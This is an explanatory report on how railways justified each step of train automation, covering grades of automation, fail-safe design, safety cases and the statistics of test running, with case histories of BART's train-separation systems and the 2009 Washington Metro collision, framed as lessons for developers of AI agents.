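# From driven to unattended trains: the evidence behind each grant of autonomy in rail, and its lessons for AI agents

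## The grades of train automation and how a step is shown to be safe

Train automation transfers a driver's tasks, and some of a signaller's, to machines. Metros have taken it furthest, mostly because tunnels and fences keep other traffic off their tracks, and they have done so in steps. On London's Victoria line, the system drives the train between stations while a driver sits in the cab. On London's Docklands Light Railway, an attendant travels with the passengers and no driver sits at the front. Vancouver's SkyTrain and the Dubai Metro need no staff aboard. Before each step, a regulator or an operator had to decide that the machine was ready, and after some accidents they changed their minds. Developers of AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools or acting on other systems) now face similar decisions, which is one reason to examine the evidence that railways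 accepted.

### Who does what at each grade

Railway engineers sort trains into five grades of automation, GoA0 to GoA4, based on a list of the jobs that people or equipment must do to run a train. The list comes from IEC 62267, the international safety standard for automated urban railways. It also appears in the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), the British safety regulator's guidance on passenger trains without staff.

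| Task | GoA0, on sight | GoA1, manual | GoA2, semi-automatic | GoA3, driverless | GoA4, unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a safe route | Staff (system controls the points) | System | System | System | System |
| Keep trains apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Keep to a safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Accelerate and brake | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
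| Avoid hitting obstacles | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Avoid hitting people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Work the doors | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Prevent injuries between cars and at the platform edge | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Check that it is safe to start | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
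| Put the train into and out of service | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Supervise the train's condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detect and handle emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff, or both |

"Staff" means that staff are responsible for the task, though they may use technical aids. The cell for acceleration and braking at GoA2 differs from the regulator's printed version, which assigns the task to staff. That contradicts the meaning of GoA2, in which the system drives the train between stations.

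The system handles much of the danger even at the lower grades of automation. At GoA1 a driver controls the train, but the signalling already sets a safe route and keeps trains apart. At GoA2 the system also controls speed and drives the train, while the driver watches the track, supervises passengers getting on and off, and deals with faults. At GoA3 nobody watches the track from the front, so the system has to prevent collisions with obstacles and people, though an attendant may still be in charge of the doors. At GoA4 the system takes over the remaining jobs, but people are still responsible for the train from a distance, and control-centre staff may handle emergencies.

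A grade therefore specifies a set of tasks, not how skilfully the machine performs them, and the same equipment can serve at more than one grade. The Docklands Light Railway has been technically capable of unattended running since its design in the 1980s, according to the Office of Rail and Road, but it is nominally GoA3. Railways can also move up a grade by making a task easier. Without platform barriers, an unattended train has to check the whole gap beside it before it leaves. Barriers with doors limit that check to the doorways. The equipment does not need to be better than a driver at noticing a fallen passenger, because far fewer passengers can fall.

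Drivers also do work that the table doesn't include. They notice damaged track, failing infrastructure and severe weather, and respond to how people behave. The British guidance lists these as matters that the driver's presence deals with indirectly. Nobody had to assign this work while there was a driver, so a railway has to identify it before removing the driver.

### Protecting the train and driving it

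*Automatic Train Control* (1976), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, distinguishes train protection from train operation. Train protection detects trains, keeps them apart, blocks conflicting routes and enforces speed limits. Train operation accelerates the train, brakes it, stops it at the platform and works the doors. Protection overrides all other functions. A braking error by automatic train operation (ATO) usually causes a station overrun, where the train stops past the required point at the platform, but an unsafe failure of automatic train protection can cause two trains to collide.

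Protection depends on train detection, which establishes whether a stretch of track is occupied. The traditional method divides the line into fixed blocks, separated by insulated joints in the rails. Each block has a track circuit, in which a battery at one end sends a current along the rails to a relay at the other. While the block is empty, the current holds up a metal arm in the relay against gravity, and the signal can show clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles short-circuit the rails, the relay loses current, and the arm falls and changes the signal. A broken rail, a dead battery or a burnt-out relay coil also lets the arm fall, so these faults stop traffic just as a train would. The track circuit protects less well if a train's wheels make poor electrical contact with the rails, because the current then keeps flowing and the occupied block appears empty.

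Signals use this information to keep trains apart. Suppose a train stands in block 4 of a line with three-colour signals. A following train meets green at the entrance to block 1, yellow at block 2 and red at block 3. If it stops at the red, block 3 stays empty between the two trains. Because a driver might miss the red, many railways put a mechanical arm, called a trip stop, beside the signal. If a train passes the red, the arm catches a trigger on the train, which applies the emergency brake. A weight or spring raises the arm and power lowers it, so it rises to the stopping position if power is lost.

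Cab signalling sends the permitted speed to the train as coded pulses of current in the rails, and the absence of any code means stop. Equipment aboard compares the permitted speed with the actual one. In the systems of the 1970s, a driver who went too fast had two or three seconds to start braking before the equipment braked the train to a full stop. ATO uses the same comparison to adjust the motors and brakes continuously, keeping the train close to the permitted speed. Railways could therefore add automatic driving to the protection they already had.

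Fixed blocks waste track because a train reserves a whole block even when it fills only a small part of it. The blocks on American metros in the 1970s ran from 40 feet to over half a mile. Communications-based train control (CBTC) avoids most of this waste. Each train calculates its position and reports it by radio, and trackside computers send the train behind a limit on how far it may go. The limit moves forward as the leading train does, which allows a shorter headway, the time between one train and the next. But CBTC depends on these reports, whereas a track circuit can detect a train whose electronics are dead. Designers therefore have to make the system treat track as occupied when a train stops reporting, and many railways keep track circuits or axle counters, which count wheels in and out of a section, as a second way to detect trains.

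### Stopping as the safe state

EN 50129 is the European standard for the safety of signalling electronics, available in English from the Dutch standards body NEN as *Railway applications* (2018). It defines a safe state as a condition that "continues to preserve safety". A fail-safe system can enter or remain in such a state when something fails.

A train's safe state is normally a standstill. A stationary train cannot run into anything, and the signalling holds other trains back from it. An aircraft in mid-air has no equivalent. Being able to stop safely makes automation considerably easier, because a protection system that has lost track of a train, or received two contradictory messages, only has to detect that something is wrong and brake, without working out the cause.

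The exceptions mostly concern the people inside. If a passenger pulls an alarm between stations, the Office of Rail and Road expects controllers to send the train on to the next suitable point, where staff and emergency services can reach it. Stopping a burning train in a tunnel may be more dangerous than stopping it at a platform, because passengers have to escape through a confined space. A stalled train is safe for a while, but passengers may eventually force the doors and climb down among live rails and moving trains. British guidance therefore calls for an evacuation plan, with timings, for every part of an unattended line, and for either a "limp home" mode or a way to make the track safe for rescuers.

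A railway's fallback mode, the way it runs or stops when it loses normal automatic control, needs its own evidence. In 1976 every American metro with automatic control, in service or under development, used it for normal running and relied on people for breakdowns and emergencies. A railway that takes the last member of staff off the train needs another way to handle those situations.

### The safety case and what counts as safe enough

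A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Under EN 50129 it has six parts. The first defines the system, down to version numbers. The second and third are reports on quality management and safety management, which show that the developers worked in a disciplined way. The fourth is a technical report that explains why the design is safe, including what happens when components fail. The fifth covers the safety cases of any other equipment the system depends on, and the sixth gives the conclusion.

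The conclusion of a safety case holds only under certain conditions. If a supplier cannot remove a hazard within its own equipment, it writes a condition for whoever installs, operates or maintains the equipment, such as a requirement to inspect a part at fixed intervals. The safety argument no longer applies if the railway ignores that condition, or if the climate, vibration or electrical interference is outside the range the case assumed.

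An independent safety assessor then judges whether the developers met the standard, whether their safety process worked, and whether the system is fit for its purpose. The assessor must be separate from the people who design, develop, operate and maintain the system. Besides reading documents, assessors can interview staff, watch tests and inspect equipment. The safety authority, usually a government body, authorises operation.

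EN 50129 leaves national and international law to decide how safe a system must be. Two tests are common. One compares the new system with what it replaces. The Office of Rail and Road, for example, expects a technical system that takes over a human function to perform at least as well as people did. This comparison needs a fair record of human performance, and it has to count the unlisted jobs described above.

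Under the other test, the railway must have reduced risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". In British law this broadly means that it must adopt a further precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An automatic train might pass the first test because it has a better safety record than a driven one, but fail the second because its owner left out a cheap obstacle detector.

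Engineers turn these tests into numbers by setting a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate, usually per hour, at which a given dangerous failure may be expected to occur. They can estimate the risk directly, derive the rate from the performance of existing systems, or use a more qualitative method. They then divide the rate among the functions that prevent the hazard. Each function's share determines its safety integrity level (SIL), on a scale from 1 to 4. SIL 4, the most demanding, covers tolerable rates from one dangerous failure per billion hours up to one per 100 million hours for each function. *What is Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, a trade-press guide from Railway-News, puts mainline signalling at SIL 4 and ATO, which drives the train, at SIL 2, usually backed by protection at a higher level.

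Rates this low are needed because a fleet runs for so many hours. A metro with 50 trains, each running 6,000 hours a year, accumulates 9 million train-hours in 30 years. At one dangerous failure per million hours, it would have nine such failures on average. At one per billion hours, the chance of any such failure in those 30 years is just under 1%, and that covers only one function on one metro.

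### What test running can show

The obvious way to demonstrate a low failure rate is to run the trains and count dangerous failures. If these occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this probability to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n hours without failure. At any higher rate, a record with no failures would have less than a 1-in-20 chance of occurring. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Demonstrating a low rate therefore takes many failure-free hours. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) sets out the hours that each SIL would need, and the example of the 50-train metro converts them into years.

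| Dangerous failures per hour | Place on the SIL scale | Failure-free hours needed (95%) | Years for 50 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100,000 | Upper limit of SIL 1 | 300,000 | 1 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Upper limit of SIL 2 | 3 million | 10 |
| Below 1 in 10 million | Upper limit of SIL 3 | 30 million | 100 |
| Below 1 in 100 million | Upper limit of SIL 4 | 300 million | 1,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 billion | Lower limit of SIL 4 | 3 billion | 10,000 |

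*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions an even stricter requirement, that a processor for urban trains fail less than once in a trillion hours. The same fleet would need 10 million years to run for that many hours.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the rule holds only if future use resembles the test and the observers catch every failure. Ladkin describes a program whose developers had deliberately avoided relying on satellite positioning. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No amount of testing without a jammer nearby would have revealed this. Correcting a fault may also introduce a new one, so hours from before the change are weaker evidence about the software after it.

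Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs that record failures without their type can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. In such logs, a false alarm looks the same as a missed danger. A railway log would have this problem if it counted a needless stop and a failure to stop as the same event.

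Prior knowledge can reduce the hours of testing needed, but only if it is very strong. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving a further t hours. A billion hours without failure would thus give only an even chance of a billion more. An observer who concludes after a thousand hours of testing that a system will typically run for a million hours before failing must, in effect, have believed it before the test.

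A development method's good track record is not enough evidence either. If the method has succeeded on all of n earlier products, then by the same reasoning, its chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance that the eleventh product falls short is still 1 in 12, far above one in a billion.

Design analysis can establish more because it combines modest facts into a strong conclusion. EN 50129 includes an example with two identical units that must both fail before anything dangerous happens. Each fails once in 10,000 hours. About 30,000 failure-free hours, or five trains running for a year, could support that rate. Suppose the system detects a failed unit and forces a safe state within an hour. Either unit may fail first, and the other must then fail within that hour, so the combined rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or two in 100 million per hour. This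 is 5,000 times lower than the rate for one unit alone. If detection takes 1,000 hours, most of the gain disappears.

The calculation assumes that the units fail independently. This is often reasonable for components that wear out, but it is wrong for two copies of one program because they contain the same mistakes. Having separate teams write their own versions helps less than one might hope. In the experiments Littlewood and Strigini reviewed, these versions tended to fail together, partly because an input that is hard for one team is hard for the others.

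EN 50129 treats design mistakes as infeasible to quantify and instead prescribes working methods that become more demanding as the SIL rises. Mathematical proof is the most powerful of these methods. A proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input, including combinations that no train would meet in 10,000 years of running. But it covers only what the specification describes. If the specification assumes that wheels always make good contact with the rails, the proof depends on that assumption too.

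Whether the prescribed methods deliver SIL 4 remains partly a matter of expert opinion. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, gathered about 710 million hours of service from European signalling equipment and found no known accident caused by its unsafe failure. Assuming one such accident gives a rate of 1.4 per billion hours, and the 3/n rule gives about four. But most unsafe failures cause no accident, because no other train is in the way. Using British figures for trains that pass red signals, Short estimated 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures for each accident. On that basis the records support a failure rate between one in 10 million and one in a million per hour, at least ten times too high for SIL 4. The shortage of data explains this result more than bad equipment does. When Short added guesses for equipment he could not count, the estimate fell to about one in 100 million,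 the edge of the SIL 4 band.

Railways and other industries can also begin with less evidence of safety if they limit or closely monitor a system's early use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this case for aircraft. A new type might make 1,000 test flights before certification, and a successful one may go on to make 100 million flights or more. The paper argues that certifiers need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. A clean record then supports the next six months with a larger fleet. EN 50129 similarly allows a railway to put a system into service before final approval, with extra precautions and monitoring. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument after two decades and found that its limits still held. They saw a case for openly accepting a less stringent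 target early in a system's life, as a social and political decision about risk.

Even with this kind of staging, there must be a reason to trust the first trains, and the trial cannot provide it. Our 50-train metro would need ten clean years to show a rate below one in a million per hour. Showing a rate a thousand times lower, one in a billion, requires design analysis and proof, which are far more practical for a small protection layer than for everything a train does. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends the same division for self-driving cars, pairing the machine-learning system with a separate safety subsystem that can prevent accidents and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

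## San Francisco Bay Area, 1972 to 1982: handing train separation to the computer

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the metro that joins San Francisco to Oakland and the suburbs across the bay, carried its first passengers in September 1972. It would now be classed as GoA2, with an operator in the cab. Its planners had promised trains every 90 seconds, but when it opened, supervisors at stations released each train by hand, about ten minutes apart. Over the next eight years BART shortened the interval, though not to 90 seconds. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulated BART's safety but not its quality of service, had to approve each reduction, and it set out in its decisions the evidence it accepted at each step.

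### A protection system that could lose a train

The California Public Utilities Commission's *General Order No. 127* (1967) required train protection to be fail-safe. If the equipment could no longer detect trains in a section of track, that section had to show as occupied.

BART divided its 71 miles of route into about 1,500 blocks, each with a track circuit that detected trains and carried the cab signals. Successive blocks behind a stationary train might have speed limits of 0, 18, 36 and 50 miles per hour, then 80 where the track is clear. If the equipment fails to detect the stationary train, the blocks behind it return to their clear-track limits, and a following train may approach at up to 80. This kind of failure also led to Washington's fatal collision in 2009. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 91846* (1980) reports that in tests in July and August 1972,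 BART's equipment did not always detect single unpowered cars or two-car trains, even powered ones.

The commission's staff also thought BART had not tested braking, propulsion and route-setting enough. They advised against full automatic operation, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 83339*. The commission let BART open anyway, on condition that a trained operator rode at the controls of every train and supervisors at stations kept the trains apart.

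Under the supervisors' rule, a train departs only when the next two stations are empty. The 1980 decision explains this with four stations, A, B, C and D. One train stands at A and another at C, both heading for D. The supervisor at A holds the train there until the supervisor at C reports that the train at C has left. The train at A may then go to B, but it must wait there until the train ahead has left D.

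BART's trains had sometimes run through stations where they were programmed to stop, so one empty station ahead was not enough. A second empty station gave such a train another chance to stop and gave controllers more time to react. The rule also relied on people reporting that a train had left, so it still worked when the track equipment failed to detect a train.

### The Fremont overrun

On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART opened, a train ran past the platform at Fremont, the end of the line, and stopped partly in the station car park. Friedlander (1975), in *Fixing BART*, traced the accident to a crystal oscillator that produced the wrong speed command. Turner (1978), in *Reliability Improvement of BART Vehicle Train Control*, explains that the frequency of an oscillator in the car represents the permitted speed, and other circuits compare it with a frequency generated by the turning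 wheels. If the oscillator's frequency is too high, a train can go too fast while appearing to obey its command.

The two-station rule could not help because no other train was involved. The operator was the remaining safeguard, but the cab did not display the speed the train was supposed to be doing (Hickman, 1994, *A Comparable Systems Analysis of San Francisco's BART*).

BART's contractors had been warned of this hazard. A 1971 analysis of the control equipment had found that a car might act on a higher speed command than intended, but the engineering consortium in charge of the project did not follow it up. Hickman blames weak oversight and political pressure to open a railway that was already three years late. BART had awarded the train control contract to the lowest bidder, Westinghouse, whose proposed system had no prototype. When service began, fewer than half the cars had been adequately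 tested before leaving the yard, and none had had its train control fully tested.

Three BART engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, had also raised doubts about the development and testing of the train control system and had taken them to members of the board. BART fired the three men in March 1972, six months before the system opened. The fault behind the overrun was in equipment that BART had put into service without the testing they wanted. But they had criticised the programme as a whole, so the overrun does not show that they had foreseen this particular fault.

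After the accident, the commission ordered BART to change the speed commands on the approach to Fremont and to put up speed signs. Operators had to stop any train that exceeded the posted speed and test the stop button whenever a train entered service. From spring 1974, BART also fitted a separate monitor that tracked commanded and actual speed. The original equipment was supposed to need no second check, and Turner notes that the monitor was not itself fail-safe.

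The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, studied the derailment in *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* and recommended replacing the fail-safe concept with a more systematic approach. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that the board wanted designers to start from the accidents they had to prevent and work back to every combination of failures that could cause one. Some transit engineers replied that good fail-safe design already did this. A finding reported in Friedlander's *Bigger bugs in Bart?* favours the board's view. The research institute Battelle had identified potentially unsafe conditions that arose only when several train detection circuits failed at once, which checking one component at a time could easily miss.

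### Replacing the station supervisors

BART's central computer could keep track of where each train was and hold the next one back, as the supervisors had been doing. Under the Computer Automated Block System (CABS), it recorded each train's last known position and kept that record even if the track equipment stopped detecting the train. It held the following train at a platform until the train ahead had demonstrably moved on. The first version kept the two-station rule, and the only change was that the computer enforced it instead of the supervisors.

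BART tested CABS on each line while the supervisors' rule remained in force, so a supervisor could still hold a train that the computer released too early. The dates come from the commission's 1974 decision.

| Line | Computer tested under the supervisors' rule | Computer allowed to replace the supervisors | One-station rule approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concord | 15 October 1973 | 20 February 1974 | 11 July 1974 |
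| Fremont, Oakland and Richmond | 14 January 1974 | 23 April 1974 | 2 July 1974 |
| San Francisco | 8 April 1974 | 21 May 1974 | 16 July 1974 |

The trial lasted 18 weeks on the first line, 14 on the next group and six on the last. Shortening the trials makes more sense if most of the risk lay in the shared central program than if it lay in each line's own equipment. The operators stayed in their cabs after the supervisors left. The computer also had to print each train's arrival and departure times at every control station, so that the commission could check that the trains were staying far enough apart.

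The next step cut the spacing between trains from two stations to one. This could reduce the headway from about ten minutes to about five, but a train that ran through a station would no longer have a second empty one ahead of it. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, which was advising a committee of the state senate, examined how the new version could fail and what would happen to the trains in each case. It required the one-station system to be at least as safe as the two-station system. It also required that, even in the worst case, a failure of CABS leave the railway with the basic protection it already had.

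CABS could meet the second requirement because it worked by holding trains back. A train it released still had to obey the speed commands in the rails. If the computer released a train too early, the basic protection would normally detect the train ahead and slow the one behind. A rear-end collision could happen only if the computer made a mistake and the track equipment failed to detect a train at the same place and time.

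This requirement ensured that the new layer would not weaken the basic protection, but that protection was still inadequate because it was the same equipment that had failed to detect trains in 1972. BART could fall back on it for a short time, but could not safely run a full service of closely spaced trains on it.

To replace the lost margin, the laboratory recommended that the computer hold a train if the one ahead had run through a station, or if the equipment had not positively detected that train leaving. It also recommended a circuit at each station that would command zero speed on the track beyond if a train ran through. This circuit worked independently of the central computer, so a computer fault could not disable it. BART adopted both measures.

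The commission's staff watched tests outside service hours and in monitor mode during normal service, when the new system ran alongside the system that controlled the trains. BART reported that every test succeeded except one, which exposed an error in the computer program, and that it fixed the error immediately. The commission approved the one-station rule in July 1974, and BART started using it at once, partly to collect data for its next application.

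### Through the tube, and the test with 36 trains

BART now wanted to run trains through the tube under the bay. The separate lines would have to merge and diverge in Oakland, so a train could conflict with one arriving from another direction as well as with the one ahead. The crossing took about eight minutes, and under the one-station rule each train would have had to wait for the one ahead to reach the far side. BART therefore created a "pseudostation" partway through the tube, where the system could hold a train. This allowed trains to run five minutes apart.

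The other precautions made the job simpler. Only the Concord and Fremont lines would use the tube, so passengers from Richmond would have to change trains. At the junctions, the computer would accept conflicting requests in the order they arrived and hold the second train at its platform. At one Oakland station, the equipment could read a train's destination only after the train had departed, so BART added another zero-speed trap there in case the train was heading into a conflict.

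By the hearings in July 1974, nobody had tested the whole system at full load. The commission's staff and the laboratory refused to give a final opinion until BART had run all 36 trains needed for the service, and the examiner kept the record open for the results. BART ran the test on Saturday 3 August. The computer system worked, but four potentially unsafe situations arose, and the commission attributed all four to staff not following the operating rules.

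The commission told BART to make sure its staff knew and followed the rules, but it also ordered changes to the equipment and procedures that had made mistakes possible. The computer could track trains only if it had their correct identities and positions, so BART had to add a check on what staff entered at start-up. When controllers released trains by hand at the junctions, they had to follow the computer's order unless they meant to change the sequence, and BART had to show them that order. They could no longer routinely override the computer at the end of the line. In the yards, a signal that automatically dispatched waiting trains could send one into an occupied block if nobody intervened. BART had to remove it, so that trains would wait until someone dispatched them.

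The test was useful because it put the computer, the junctions and the staff under load together, but it provided very little evidence about rare failures. Even if all 36 trains had run for a full 24 hours, they would have accumulated only 864 train-hours. By the 3/n rule, completing those hours without a dangerous failure would show only that such failures happened less than about once in 290 train-hours. The case for safety rested mainly on the laboratory's analysis and the layers of protection, and the test checked whether BART could operate those layers. Service through the tube began on 16 September 1974.

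### What Congress's study made of BART

The Office of Technology Assessment studied BART and four other American metros for its 1976 report and concluded that automatic train protection was safer than relying on people and rules. Its best evidence came from Chicago, where only some lines had automatic protection. Chicago's trains had 35 collisions and 52 derailments between 1965 and 1974. Human error contributed to all the collisions and 31 of the derailments, while the newer in-cab signalling contributed to only one accident. The report does not give the distance trains ran under each system, so the comparison is rough, but the errors were largely the kind that automatic protection is designed to prevent.

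The office found no clear safety benefit from automatic driving. Once passengers had got used to a new line, injuries from sudden movements and closing doors were about as common on automatically driven metros as on those with human drivers. The doubts that held back BART's service were mostly about the system that kept trains apart, although its automatic driving had attracted most of the attention.

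The study also criticised BART's designers for making too little use of the operator as a backup. Monitoring an automatic train is monotonous, and an operator who has little to do may not be ready when something goes wrong. A fallback that depends on people may also be weakest when they suddenly have to use it, and a 1975 collision in Boston may be an example. After a trip stop failed, staff moved trains past it under a rule that required drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they could see. One train struck another in a tunnel, a third then hit the second, and 130 people reported injuries. The official cause was undecided when the office wrote, but the office suspected a lapse in the manual procedure.

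The office attributed BART's difficulties more to specific engineering defects and poor management than to automatic train control itself. BART's later history mostly supports this view. It managed to run trains closer together by repairing its existing system and adding another layer of protection, and it kept its train operators.

### Tracking trains block by block

CABS reduced service and caused delays. By 1980, it limited BART to about one train every seven minutes. Several times a year, both central computers failed, and every train had to wait at the next station until staff had identified all the trains again. A broken-down train had to stop at every platform on its way to a siding, delaying every train behind it.

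BART's solution was the Sequential Occupancy Release System (SORS), which tracks trains from block to block instead of from station to station. It treats a block as occupied until it detects the train in the next one. Suppose a train passes from block 10 into block 11, and the equipment in block 11 fails to detect it. The basic protection registers both blocks as empty and raises the permitted speed behind the train. SORS still treats block 10 as occupied, so the following train has to stop, and the missed detection causes a delay instead of a collision.

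SORS also had a better fallback mode. Each of 26 control stations had two computers, and either one could protect the trains in the station's area. If both failed, local equipment limited trains there to 27 miles per hour while the rest of the railway ran normally.

Closer spacing also exposed problems that the long gaps had hidden. BART had designed its signalling on the assumption that trains could slow by 2.7 miles per hour each second. In wet conditions they braked more slowly and routinely overshot the expected stopping distance. The lowest rate BART measured was 1.73, and it chose to assume 1.2 for open track and generally 1.6 for covered track. On level track, a train braking from 80 miles per hour stops in about 1,740 feet at the original rate but needs about 3,900 feet at 1.2. CABS, though introduced for another reason, had kept trains far enough apart for this not to matter.

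BART therefore had to reprogram about 10,000 speed commands before it could remove the old rule. It also corrected two design faults, one in the equipment that sent speed commands and one in the equipment that received them. The new braking figures assumed that tunnels stay dry, but the commission's staff found parts of the line under San Francisco wet for six to eight weeks in early 1979. BART agreed to use the lower braking rate there.

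SORS passed its first acceptance tests in early 1975 and then ran for about five years while CABS still controlled train separation. In early 1978, BART held six full-scale demonstrations with trains three minutes apart. In the one on 12 February, operators reported stopping closer to the train ahead than the SORS rules allowed. Nobody was in danger, and BART found the design error within days and changed the system. The other five demonstrations succeeded.

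The commission accepted that no formula could establish whether this was safe enough. It relied on the judgement of BART, its own staff and the laboratory that SORS would be at least as safe as CABS. Nobody opposed the change itself, but the hearings took 51 days, mostly because BART and the commission's staff disagreed about the conditions.

### The disputes behind the 1980 approval

BART and the staff disagreed about how to monitor SORS. BART proposed to film the SORS display panels for the first 48 hours at each station, and for at least ten hours after any suspected failure. Operators would use painted markers on the track and flashing tail lights to spot trains that came too close. The staff wanted permanent equipment that recorded every input and output of the SORS computers for as long as BART relied on them.

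BART argued that its engineers could investigate problems as they arose, as they had in February 1978, and that no recorder would explain every incident. The staff replied that the remaining faults would become rarer as SORS improved. A fault might take weeks to recur, or recur at a station with no camera, while passengers remained exposed to it. Without a recording, the commission might have to choose between closing the railway, going back to CABS and hoping for the best. The staff's witness also doubted that BART would stop a busy passenger service to repeat the experiments it had run in 1978.

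The staff had the better argument. The more than one million station-hours from five years at 26 stations count as evidence only if someone would have noticed a failure, and the staff's witness testified that BART had not always fully explained cases in which SORS failed to track a train. The commission estimated that permanent recording would cost about 1.1 cents per passenger trip. Before committing BART to a permanent system, it ordered a year of continuous filming at every SORS station, with a report on cost and effectiveness after nine months.

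BART and the staff also disagreed about points within a block where the system changed the speed command as a train passed. SORS tracked only whole blocks, so it could not back up train detection at these points. BART regarded the risk as negligible, while the staff said that nobody could quantify it. They settled the matter by reviewing what each of the 233 points was for, which made the argument over probability less important. BART agreed to disable 40 that did nothing essential and to modify 29 other speed settings, and it kept those it needed for tasks such as stopping trains at platforms.

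BART also wanted to switch SORS off at night, when it moved empty trains and maintained the track. The staff insisted that employees deserved the same protection as passengers. In January 1975, a BART train carrying no passengers had hit a maintenance vehicle in a fatal accident. Hickman blames the detection system because it could not detect such vehicles, while the Office of Technology Assessment blames mistakes by the vehicle's driver and a supervisor. The commission allowed BART to turn SORS off at night only if approved procedures kept trains apart.

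BART had to introduce the new spacing gradually. It had to run at least six stations together under SORS for 30 days before extending it beyond the central area. It could run no more than 36 trains for the first 30 days and had to report on the central computer's capacity before exceeding 43. It also had to stay ready to restore CABS until 90 days after the whole railway had switched to SORS. The commission still required a trained operator at the controls of every train.

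### Fire, and the limit on trains in the tube

A fire in the tube on 17 January 1979 delayed the decision and raised concerns about closer spacing beyond the risk of collision. More people would be in the tube at once, and smoke from a burning train might reach a train stopped behind it. BART proposed allowing only one train at a time between any two ventilation outlets, and the commission adopted this rule.

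BART argued that passengers would be no worse off overall, because more frequent trains would be less crowded and easier to evacuate. The commission agreed with much of this but rejected the use of average loads. CABS allowed at most two trains in one bore of the tube, with up to 3,300 people aboard if both were packed, while SORS allowed six, with up to 9,900. BART's safety director conceded under questioning by the judge that emergency planning had to assume the worst case. So even if SORS was at least as safe as CABS at preventing collisions, it could make a fire much harder to handle.

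The commission approved the closer spacing on 3 June 1980, allowing BART to increase traffic through the tube from ten trains an hour to 16 or 17. While BART replaced its seats with less flammable ones, it could normally run no more than two trains in each bore at a time, or up to four when operations required it. BART had said it would exceed two only occasionally, and it had to report every week how often it did so that the commission could check. In the meantime, BART and the staff were to work out long-term procedures for limiting the number of trains and passengers.

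BART finished replacing the seats on 1 November 1980 and asked in 1982 to stop sending the weekly reports. It calculated that more than two trains were in a bore for eight or nine minutes a day. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Opinion on Petition for Modification of Decision 91846* (1982), the commission's staff calculated about 27 minutes. BART had included evenings and weekends, when it ran about half as many trains, whereas the staff counted only weekdays from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. The staff's figure was the better guide to the risk at busy times, but they considered even 27 minutes acceptably low. The commission ended the reports and left the four-train limit in force.

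## Washington, 1976 to 2026: automatic driving withdrawn and restored

Washington's metro opened in March 1976 with equipment that could drive trains between stations while an operator watched from the cab, which would now count as GoA2. After a collision killed nine people in June 2009, the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the metro, switched every train to manual driving for 15 years. The collision happened because train detection failed, as it had at BART in 1972, and not because of automatic driving. Manual trains depend on train detection as much as automatic ones do.

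### How train detection lost a train

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), traced the failure to a single track circuit near Fort Totten station on the Red Line. Washington's track circuits use a coded audio-frequency signal instead of a battery's steady current. A transmitter at one end of the block sends the signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. Like battery circuits, they are fail-safe if the signal disappears, but not if the receiver picks up a false signal that resembles the real one.

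At Fort Totten, an amplifier in the transmitter was producing unwanted pulses, a fault called parasitic oscillation. The pulses reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of the rails. They were synchronized with the coded signal, so the receiver accepted them and the block appeared empty even when a train stood in it.

The pulses became strong enough to do this on 17 June 2009, when a crew replaced the device that feeds the signal into the rails. To get the circuit working again, they raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, which was within its design range. For the next five days, the circuit missed almost every train that crossed the block. In later tests it detected trains properly at 30% and at 60%, so a check at a slightly different setting would have found nothing wrong.

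Nobody noticed, partly because of another fail-safe feature. The system sends speed commands only to blocks where it detects a train, and a train that receives no command brakes. Each undetected train began to slow, but its momentum carried it into the next block, where the system detected it and resumed sending commands. Operators were used to brief losses of speed commands in heavy traffic and reported nothing.

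On 22 June, train 214 entered the block at about 25 miles per hour. It was allowed to do 45, but its operator was driving manually, against WMATA's rules, and had been slowing down behind another train. This time the train stopped inside the block, which was 738 feet long, more than enough to hold its six cars. Train 112, running automatically, had stopped some way behind. After 39 seconds its speed command returned to 55 miles per hour and it accelerated. A curve and a fence hid the stationary train from train 112's operator, who applied the emergency brake too late. The trains collided about 48 seconds after the 55 mph command, killing her and others.

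Automatic train operation had followed the speed command, as it was supposed to. The command was wrong because automatic train protection had stopped detecting train 214. The NTSB concluded that the circuit was failing to detect trains whether they were driven manually or automatically, and noted that an automatic train moving slowly in congestion could have stopped in the same place.

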